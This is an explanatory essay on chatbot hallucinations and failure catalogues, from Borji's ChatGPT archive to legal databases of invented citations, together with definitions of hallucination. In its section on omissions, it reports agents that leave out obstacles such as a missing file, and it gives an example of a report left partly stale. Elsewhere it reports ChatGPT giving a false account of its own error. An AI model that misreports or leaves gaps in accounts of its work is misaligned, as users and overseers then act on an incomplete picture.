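# Hallucination and other chatbot failures as evidence of unreliability

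## The argument from chatbot failures to unreliability

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in conversational language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made chatbots widely known, and its rivals now include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to assign probabilities to text, and so can generate new text. People use chatbots to look things up, and some of the answers they get are hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Since 2022 critics have collected hallucinations and other mistakes as evidence that chatbots are unreliable, meaning that they do not tend to give true answers across the range of questions people ask them.

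In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They asked three times on 11 May 2025, adding, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model returned 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Even a reader who knew nothing about Kalai could tell that at least two of the answers were wrong because they differed, but someone who asked only once would not have had that clue. The model gave a date every time, although the prompt asked for one only if it knew.

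Other questions produced similar results. Asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different title and year, none of them correct. In November 2025 the researchers asked newer chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The researchers picked these questions to illustrate a point, so the answers don't measure how often chatbots are wrong.

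### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For instance, it may split "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. The code takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each possible next token.

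The parameters start out random and get their values in training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of text from a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the parameters slightly to make "had" more probable. It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through the whole collection. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for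 one in a hundred.

This procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false, but the model learns facts because they help with prediction. If a model assigns a high probability to "Kate Winslet" after "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", it has in effect answered a question.

A model that has only been pretrained is poor at conversation. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because the question resembled a line from an exam paper. Post-training, the second stage, adjusts the model to answer helpfully and acceptably. Developers may train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They may also have people pick the better of two answers, use those choices to train a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot's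 model to produce answers that score higher. The model still generates text one token at a time after this stage, but its probabilities no longer simply reflect the text of the internet. CSET therefore calls the popular account of these systems, that they predict the next word, "an incomplete description".

When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, and the software picks one of the likely candidates. It adds that token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

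$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The choice among candidates, called sampling, usually involves some chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At a low temperature the most likely token nearly always wins, and at a higher one the text varies more. OpenAI gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could reasonably continue with "right", "around" or "back", and notes that the same question may therefore get different answers at different times. The simplest explanation for the three birthdays is that the model spread its probability over many dates, so three draws were unlikely to agree. To explain why the model gives a date at all, Kalai and colleagues point to facts that are rare in the training text and to tests that reward guessing.

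Current products often take extra steps before they answer, such as searching the web. By December 2024 ChatGPT had a search function that could link to web pages, and OpenAI ran a separate crawler to support it, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). In such a system, the software gives the model text from the pages it finds along with the user's question, so the answer can draw on a document the user can open and read. None of the three chatbots that got Kalai's dissertation wrong had searched the web.

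The other addition is extended reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, says that the company trains its reasoning models "to think before they answer". The model generates a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before the text meant for the user. This can make a large difference even on a trivial task. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1.

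### Abstention, calibration and reliance

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that lacked the date should have abstained on the birthday question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much abstention matters by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The two models gave nearly the same number of correct answers, but when the later model gave a definite answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier one. The later model's error rate is 26% if one counts all the questions, or 54% if one counts only those it answered.

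Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Calibration differs from knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. A chatbot could likewise know little and still be well calibrated, if it expressed low confidence on the kinds of questions it often got wrong.

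To rely on an answer is to act on it, or form a belief from it, assuming it is right and without checking. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) cites the case of a lawyer who did this, presenting a court with precedents that ChatGPT had made up. If the lawyer had looked up the cases before filing, the same false answer would have wasted only a few minutes.

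A chatbot's developer is the company that trains the model, and its deployer is the company that offers the model to users in a product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. Microsoft is a deployer when it uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistants.

### The five premises

The argument from "chatbots make mistakes like these" to "chatbots cannot be relied on, and someone should answer for it" has five premises.

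1. Chatbots produce false or unsupported statements of recognisable kinds.
2. They do so often enough, in the uses people make of them, to matter.
3. The wrong answers look like the right ones, so users cannot sort them.
4. A source of which this is true does not justify belief without checking.
5. Whoever offers such a source in a way that invites reliance bears responsibility for the results.

Premise 1 is a claim that certain things happen, so genuine examples are enough to establish it. A few invented citations show that chatbots invent citations, but not how often. Premise 2 depends both on how often chatbots fail and on what people use the answers for. Kalai and colleagues (2026) remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable for one use and intolerable for another.

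The argument needs premise 3 because frequent errors do little harm when people can see them. A traveller who finds half the departure times on a timetable smudged knows which ones to ask about. If half of them are instead clearly printed but wrong, the traveller has no reason to doubt any one more than the rest.

Premise 4 moves the argument from measurement to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what gives a person good grounds for a belief. The words "without checking" limit the premise so that it allows for a reader who takes a lead from a chatbot and then confirms it elsewhere. Premise 5 is about conduct, and it depends on how a company presents its product. A company that offers a chatbot as a guide to its own refund policy invites reliance in a way that a company offering a story generator does not.

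### Who presses the argument and who resists it

The people who compile lists of chatbot failures supply the examples for premise 1. Augenstein and colleagues, who included academic researchers and staff of fact-checking organisations, made much of the rest of the argument in 2023, when they warned about ChatGPT and its competitors. They described chatbots as seeming like "authoritative liars", whose confident tone and fluent style can keep a reader from noticing a false claim. They also worried about a halo effect, in which a good answer on one topic leads a user to expect good answers on every other. They concluded that users must learn how the systems work and not trust responses blindly, and they called for regulatory reform as well as better technology. Some of their complaints were specific to the products of the time. For example, they preferred search engines to ChatGPT partly because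 search engines showed their sources clearly, but ChatGPT has since gained a search function.

Developers acknowledge that the failures happen. OpenAI has told its users that ChatGPT "will occasionally make up facts", and in 2025 it called hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models (LLMs). That is a weaker claim than saying that failures happen often enough to matter. Kalai and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucination to the way developers train and test models "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They add that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and they hold that models can learn to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Three of the paper's four authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, so they have a stake in the answer. Kalai and colleagues nonetheless agree with critics that confident falsehoods persist in the best current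 systems and make them less useful where reliability is critical, but they reject the inference from how chatbots perform now to how they must always perform.

Four of the argument's premises depend on premise 1, but a critic can accept some of those four and reject others. Programmers, for example, might find that a chatbot's mistakes are common but easy to catch, because faulty code often fails when they run it. For their purposes, premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false. A philosopher could accept every factual claim about errors but deny that errors make it unreasonable to believe a chatbot without checking, arguing that people reasonably take the word of fallible doctors and encyclopedias every day.

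Premises 4 and 5 are also independent of each other. Someone might accept the claim about responsibility but reject the one about belief, holding a company responsible for its chatbot's false answer because the customer had good reason to believe it. Someone else might agree that nobody should believe a chatbot without checking, and conclude that a user who had read the warning is solely responsible for being misled.

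## Catalogues of chatbot failures and their categories

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days more than a million people had tried it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis soon began a public collection of errors by ChatGPT and other language models. Marcus announced the collection in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, where he also wrote that ChatGPT was not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3.

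Anyone could add an example or look through the data. According to the copy of the announcement in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, contributors had to name the model, describe the error, supply either a screenshot or the text, and give an email address for verification. The screenshot or text matters because answers vary from one try to the next, so a reader who repeats the question and gets a good answer hasn't shown that the entry is wrong.

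*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorts ChatGPT's mistakes into categories. The first version appeared in February 2023 and the final one in April. Most of the examples came from Twitter. Borji's main inspiration was a list on GitHub, and he cited the Marcus and Davis collection as a similar effort. Davis wrote several of the puzzles in the archive, and Borji wrote others.

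Borji meant the archive as a reference point for measuring chatbots' progress. He wanted a standard set of questions "instead of relying on subjective opinions", and suggested that developers could also use the failures to generate data for training and testing. But the archive has no scoring scheme, and Borji didn't count how many questions of each kind ChatGPT got right. He wrote that the categories "were selected arbitrarily", that one failure could belong to several, and that riddles, poetry or medicine could have been categories too.

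There are eleven categories. The table gives an entry from each, with a description of the fault that is not part of the archive.

| Category | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Given clues about the order in which four people reached a party, ChatGPT could not work out who came first | Invalid inference |
| Logic | Told that Mike's mum had four children, three of them Luis, Drake and Matilda, it answered that the fourth name was impossible to determine | Invalid inference |
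| Mathematics | It gave 16 × 38 × 42 × 22 × 20 × 19 as 164,079,320, when the product is 213,480,960 | False statement |
| Factual errors | It claimed that an abacus is faster than DNA computing for deep learning | False statement |
| Bias | It wrote a program that used race and gender to judge whether someone would be a good scientist, and the program favoured white men | Prejudice presented as a method |
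| Humour | It gave long advice on befriending a squirrel where "Act like a nut!" would have been funnier | Weak joke |
| Coding | It failed ten times to write a program that prints a grid of numbers in a spiral from the centre outward | Faulty program |
| Syntax and spelling | It gave a position for the letter "o" in "strengths" | False statement |
| Self-awareness | It gave no straightforward answer about the size of its memory | Missing information |
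| Ethics | It could give conflicting advice on the same moral question | Self-contradiction |
| Other | Its answers tended to be long, formal and neutral | Style |

### Failures that bear on trust in an answer

Only some of these faults matter to someone deciding whether to believe ChatGPT, and false statements are the clearest example. ChatGPT answered that 103 is not a prime number because 3 and 101 both divide it evenly, but dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 2. The stated reason makes the answer look checked, so a reader who didn't try the division might trust it more than a bare "no".

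Many of the spelling entries are false statements too. ChatGPT said that "strengths" has an "o" between the "e" and the "n", although the word has no "o". It also said that the letters in "hey, can you help me?" are enough to spell "hello", although the question has only one "l". A language model receives tokens rather than letters, which probably explains why a system that could write fluent essays failed at questions like these.

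In other entries ChatGPT had all the facts it needed and drew the wrong conclusion. In one puzzle, the speaker was 6 when their sister was half that age, and is now 70. The sister is three years younger, so she is now 67. ChatGPT answered 73, which is 70 plus 3 instead of 70 minus 3.

Borji also tried a harder problem, comparing its difficulty to that of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Given that $x + \frac{1}{x} = -1$, the task is to find $x^{2023} + \frac{1}{x^{2023}}$. Multiplying the given equation by $x$ and rearranging gives $x^2 + x + 1 = 0$. Multiplying that by $x - 1$ gives $x^3 - 1 = 0$, so $x^3 = 1$. Since 2023 is 3 × 674 + 1, it follows that

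$$x^{2023} = (x^3)^{674} \cdot x = x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^{2023} + \frac{1}{x^{2023}} = x + \frac{1}{x} = -1.$$

ChatGPT wrote more than a dozen lines of algebra, concluded that $x = -1$, and gave the answer as −2. A reader who thought to substitute $x = -1$ into the original equation could have caught the mistake without following the algebra, because the result is −2 instead of the −1 stated in the question.

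One of the coding entries shows a similar problem. Borji asked for a program that makes a given sum from 1-unit and 2-unit coins, using as close to equal numbers of each as possible. For a total of 100, the best choice is 34 ones and 33 twos, but ChatGPT's program returns 50 twos and no ones. The program runs without an error message, so a programmer would notice the fault only by looking at the output and knowing roughly what it should be.

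Some answers contradict themselves. ChatGPT said that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, then gave Jupiter's density as about 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as about 0.69. In another entry, it said that Paige Pierce and Paul McBeth had never won the disc golf world championship in the same year, but the years it listed for their titles overlapped in 2012, 2014 and 2015. An attentive reader can catch contradictions like these without knowing the subject. Contradictions between separate answers are harder to catch. Examples are the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai and ChatGPT's answers about how many sons the Prophet Muhammad had, which ranged from two to four.

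A chatbot can also describe itself falsely. When the user pointed out the contradiction about the planets, ChatGPT apologised and said it had "inadvertently" written that Saturn is less dense than Jupiter. It said it had meant to write that Jupiter is less than half as dense as Earth, which is true but irrelevant to the question. ChatGPT had withdrawn the correct part of its answer and kept the wrong part, so a user who believed the explanation would have concluded that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. There is also no reason to think the explanation described what had happened inside the model.

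Most of the entries under self-awareness are less relevant to trust. ChatGPT could not give the number of layers in its own model, but Borji suspected that OpenAI had withheld such details on purpose. Other entries concern whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on the same technology, had shown signs of emotion. Settling that question wouldn't help a user decide whether to trust Bing for factual information such as train times.

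Some entries in the bias category bear more directly on trust than others. The program for picking out scientists does so directly, since it presents a prejudice as a way to assess people. An entry about jokes is harder to classify. ChatGPT told a joke about Persians and then declined to tell one about Arabs, but when the user asked in the opposite order, it declined both requests. This inconsistency might annoy or offend people, but it didn't give anyone a false belief about the world.

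Borji's last category lists eight complaints about ChatGPT, seven of which have no bearing on whether an answer is true. These include verbosity, formality, weak jokes, awkward use of idioms, and neutrality where people tend to take sides. Such faults can still stop someone from getting work done. *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024), a study of people using ChatGPT for software tasks, counts any response that fails to help complete the task as a failure. Of its three broad categories, only incomplete or incorrect responses are chiefly about being wrong. The other two are poorly managed information that overloads the user and lost context that makes the user repeat work.

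### Entries with disputable answers

Some of ChatGPT's answers were not clearly wrong. One question was how many of five birds remain on a branch after someone shoots one off it, and ChatGPT answered four. Borji wrote that the correct answer is "of course" none, presumably because the shot would frighten the others away. But a teacher who set the question as a subtraction exercise would mark four as correct.

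In another riddle, ChatGPT had to name the colour of a bear that walks past a house with "four windows facing south". In the traditional version all four walls face south, which is possible only at the North Pole, so the bear must be white. ChatGPT failed to give what Borji called "the straightforward answer", but the version in the archive doesn't have one, because a house in Ohio can also have four windows in its south wall.

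A third entry tests whether one sentence follows from another. In the first sentence, a woman "does not disagree" with her brother's opinion, and in the second she agrees with it. ChatGPT answered that the second doesn't follow, and Borji counted this as a failure. But someone who hasn't made up her mind neither agrees nor disagrees. The instructions are also ambiguous, because they ask for "yes", "no" or "neutral", and "no" could mean either that the second sentence doesn't follow or that the first rules it out.

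ChatGPT's essay on a blue wolf is listed under factual errors, as an example of inventing something that doesn't exist. The user had asked for an essay about "a new type of blue wolf discovered by scientists", and ChatGPT supplied the animal's length, weight and pigments. A better response would have mentioned that no such discovery was known. But the prompt doesn't show whether the user believed the wolf was real or wanted fiction, and the essay is a failure only in the first case.

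Borji also asked ChatGPT to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. ChatGPT correctly replied that the problem was unsolved. The archive lists this among ChatGPT's limitations, as a sign that it couldn't produce new mathematics. But the reply counts in ChatGPT's favour when judging whether to believe a chatbot, because it didn't invent a proof.

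Disputable entries like these don't undermine premise 1, since the answer about 103 is wrong by anyone's standard. But they make it risky to argue from the number of entries in a catalogue, or to use the archive as an answer key for later models without first correcting it.

### What became of the 2023 failures

Some failures had disappeared before the archive was finished. Early versions of ChatGPT couldn't tell what was too small in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small." The version of 30 January 2023, two months after the first release, correctly answered that it was the suitcase. The same version no longer wrote the biased program about scientists and replied that race and gender have no bearing on the matter. Borji reports both changes and warns that newer versions may have fixed other failures in the archive.

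A chatbot may answer a catalogued question correctly and still have the weakness that the question exposed. ChatGPT correctly answered that a Mr. Smith with four daughters, each of whom has a brother, has five children. When Borji changed this to a father with four sons, each of whom has a sister, ChatGPT answered eight. Borji took this as a sign that ChatGPT was partly repeating answers from its training data. Publishing a question makes this more likely, since developers keep collecting text from the web, so Borji recommended keeping future test questions private. A 2026 model that correctly identifies 103 as prime may have learned to test for primes, or its training data may have included the archive.

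Later work on new problems is better evidence, and AI has improved a great deal at mathematics since 2023. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it before. Borji's remark that ChatGPT seemed unable to solve open problems was fair in 2023 but is no longer true of AI.

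Programming has changed almost as much. Borji gave ChatGPT exercises of a page or less. It solved one about the contents of baskets but failed when the question asked for a product instead of a sum. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. But failures remain common on demanding work. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 test grades AI-written changes to software by whether the person in charge of the project would accept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison.

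The mathematics and coding sections of the archive are now mainly of historical interest, but chatbots still make the kind of factual errors it records. The wrong expansions of "PGGB" that Kalai and colleagues collected in November 2025 would have fitted into Borji's fourth category.

### Court filings with invented citations

The best-known later catalogue, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only law. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, was discussing the limits of language models in law and found little data on hallucinations. His catalogue now lists court decisions from around the world that deal with hallucinated material, mostly invented citations. A decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. An allegation by the other side isn't enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions at his discretion.

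This rule gives the entries better support than Borji's, which relied on screenshots from Twitter and his own answer key. Charlotin's entries normally rest on a judge who looked for the cited case and couldn't find it. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained further invented citations. Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in this entry. The database's total is therefore a count of decisions, and the number of individual falsehoods must be considerably higher.

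A few entries are less clear-cut. In a 2023 Australian appeal, a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities, but the judges wrote only that he had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. In a Brazilian case that year, a lawyer submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Charlotin classes it as a fabricated exhibit, but a fable is hardly a hallucination if everyone knows it is fiction.

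The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

New cases have slowed, however. Robert counts 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, about half the third quarter's daily rate. According to Robert, Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Some of the drop may be due to delays in finding decisions. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held 712 at the end of 2025. If all these figures count the same thing, Charlotin has since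 found more than 200 older decisions, and may yet find more from recent months. Still, the fourth quarter would need a great many late additions to reach the level of the first.

The decline matters because judges have cited the database as evidence of a growing problem. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in the southern United States, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". It cited Charlotin's count, which then stood at 239 cases involving American lawyers. The first quarter of 2026 has had the most cases of any quarter that year so far. But Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

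Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions on these filings involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put their share at about 60% of 1,058 American cases in June. Many of these people use a chatbot because they can't get a lawyer, and they may lack the training or paid databases to check its answers.

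The United States also accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases that Vaquill, a legal software company, found in the list on 12 October. Charlotin says his coverage is stronger for that country because court information is easier to get. Counts also depend on which cases they include. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected as well as confirmed ones, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

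The errors have become harder to spot. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database up to mid-December 2025, followed by types such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit was saying that the problem had shifted and now often took the form of false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A clerk can expose an invented case by searching for its name. Exposing a false quotation requires opening the opinion and looking for the words, and finding that a filing misstates what a case decided requires reading and understanding the case.

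Bloomberg Law's opinion piece *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes filings in which every citation is real but the argument shows that no lawyer has engaged with the record. Such a filing could badly harm a client but never enter Charlotin's database, because it contains nothing a judge would call a hallucination. The fall in his quarterly figures is good evidence that invented citations are becoming less common in court, but weaker evidence that chatbots' legal work has become sound.

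### Catalogues that start from documents, harms and conversations

Charlotin can list only what a court has noticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) avoids this limit by checking documents directly. The audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four research collections, including PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. After language models came into wide use, references to works that don't exist rose sharply. Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. These figures don't give an error rate for 2025, because the 111 million references are not all from that year.

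The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. They were more common in fields that had taken up AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams of early-career researchers. They also tended to credit already prominent scholars, and men more than women. Yin found that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientific publishing has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer in court, who has a direct interest in looking up every citation.

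Other catalogues start from reported harms. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT's release, draws on a list of more than 800 incidents that journalism professionals helped compile. It uses 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a supposed AI system caused the reported harm. The researchers tagged each case with a cause of failure, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds. They therefore derived their categories from the cases, whereas Borji described his own as arbitrary.

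The AI Incident Database is a public record of harms involving AI systems of all kinds. One entry from 2026 concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had reportedly flagged and reviewed the suspect's earlier ChatGPT conversations about gun violence and banned the account, but had not alerted the police. The alleged failure concerns the company's decision about when to call the police and does not involve a false answer from the chatbot. Anyone who cites the number of entries in such a database as evidence of unreliable information would first have to remove cases like this one.

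A catalogue that starts from harm also misses errors that did no visible damage, and a collection of complaints misses errors that nobody noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) tries to include the unnoticed ones by sorting real conversations according to how the user reacted. A failure is visible if the user corrects the chatbot, shows frustration or repeats the request, and invisible if the user lets a wrong or inadequate answer pass. A mixed conversation contains both, as when a user corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the chatbot has dropped one of the requirements. An AI system assigned these labels from written definitions, so some may be wrong. Invisible failures still matter most for premise 3, and screenshots of chatbot blunders can't document them, because the people who post the screenshots have noticed the blunders.

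### Stale answers, changed answers and omissions

Outdated answers are one kind of failure that doesn't fit well into a catalogue of wrong answers. ChatGPT's reply about disc golf included a warning that its training data ended in 2021, so a championship from 2022 could not have been in it. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that Charlotin's classes of error include reliance on outdated law. A chatbot that answers from text collected before July 2026 would describe the Jacobian conjecture as an open problem, which was correct for decades and is now false. In such cases the model has invented nothing, and its sources may all have been accurate when written. Searching the web helps if the search finds a recent page and the chatbot uses it.

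Another kind of failure appears only when the user challenges an answer. Borji's last category is about style except for one item, which is that ChatGPT, when told it was wrong, might apologise, correct itself or repeat its original answer, depending on the context. An apology is therefore poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. If a user doubts a correct date and the chatbot apologises and replaces it with a false one, a catalogue that recorded only first answers would count the conversation as a success, although the user left with a false belief.

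Omissions have become more important as developers have turned chatbots into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using files, programs and websites. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) compared its new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in its coding agent, Codex, by adding instructions.

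An agent can fail to mention an obstacle without writing anything false. For example, a manager might ask an agent to update a sales report from three regional spreadsheets, one of which is missing. The agent updates two regions, leaves last quarter's figures in place for the third, and replies with an accurate list of the changes it made. A fact-checker would find no errors in the reply, but the manager would still send out a report with old numbers.

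## What counts as a hallucination

Whether the agent's accurate but incomplete reply is a hallucination depends on the definition, as it does for much simpler answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

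OpenAI alone has described hallucination in different ways. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* quotes two of its descriptions from May 2023: "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty", which fits an invented court case, and "a model's logical mistakes", which fits an incorrect sum.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which excludes gibberish, something current models rarely produce. In their mathematical analysis, they divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. They acknowledge that for a long answer, such as a biography, it would be more natural to speak of degrees of hallucination. They also consider only the prompt and the response, so if a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, an accurate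 answer about mobile phones doesn't count as a hallucination.

The 2026 version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, changes the definition to "confident, plausible falsehoods", which seems to exclude a wrong date that the chatbot offers as a guess. The researchers say they "side-step" the difficulties of definition by analysing an abstract set of errors. That is reasonable for a theorem, but anyone who wants to count hallucinations in real answers still has to decide what belongs in the set.

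Kalai and colleagues define hallucination in terms of a statement's truth, but they mention a common alternative, on which a hallucination is output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their results cover both definitions because they assume that the training data contain no errors, and a false statement can't be grounded in true ones. Real training data do contain errors, so a chatbot can make a false statement that its training data strongly support. It can also make a true statement that neither the data nor the prompt supports.

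Before ChatGPT, researchers working on translation and summarisation identified hallucinations by comparing a model's output with its source text. In summarisation, a hallucination was anything the source didn't support, even if it was true. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues helped standardise the distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Šekrst (2024) illustrates both in *Chinese Chat Room*. If the source dates the Mona Lisa to 1503 and the output dates it to 1815, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the output adds that Leonardo liked long walks, which the source doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic, even though he may well have liked them.

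Kalai and colleagues instead use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. A true remark about Leonardo's walks would not be a hallucination under their definition. Rates of extrinsic hallucination from two studies could therefore measure different things.

A related distinction is between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the text supplied. The answer about Sherlock Holmes is factual but unfaithful, whereas a summary can faithfully repeat a newspaper's mistake. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, counts credible-looking output as hallucination if it fails either test, and sorts the failures into 11 detailed categories. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) adds logical fallacies as a third main type, which covers answers like ChatGPT's 73 for the younger sister's age, where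 the question contained every fact needed.

Liu and colleagues try to fit all of these into one scheme. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world, which settles what is true, a view, which is the part of that world available to the model, and a conflict policy, which decides which source wins when two disagree. Each claim $c$ in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then true, false or unknown, and the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

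$$y \text{ is a hallucination} \iff \text{there is a } c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

$C(y)$ is the set of claims in the answer, and $T_{W,P}$ assigns each claim a status, given the reference world $W$ and the conflict policy $P$. In one example, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations of $2.3 billion, and the summary claims that revenue exceeded expectations. The article is the reference world, so the claim is false. In the Holmes example, the claim's status depends on whether the conflict policy gives the supplied sentence priority over general knowledge.

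The scheme handles the Holmes case well, but it doesn't match every earlier definition. In another example, a model invents a capital and a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false because a retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital, but they mark the population as unknown. Under their scheme, the invented population would therefore not be a hallucination by itself, although it is clearly an extrinsic one in Ji's sense. Researchers could treat unsupported claims as false, but they would have to state that rule.

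### Rathkopf's three conditions

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf considers hallucination in scientific uses of AI, where a model may produce a protein structure or a weather map instead of an answer in words. In *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026), he counts an output as a hallucination if it meets three conditions.

To be a hallucination, an output must misrepresent its target when interpreted the way people usually interpret outputs of that kind. Rathkopf's example is a website of computer-generated cat pictures. People normally assume a photograph shows a particular animal that was in a particular place, so these pictures misrepresent. A viewer who knows they are computer-generated can still learn from them what cats look like. Rathkopf therefore doesn't require that a hallucination mislead anyone, and an error that someone has flagged is still a hallucination.

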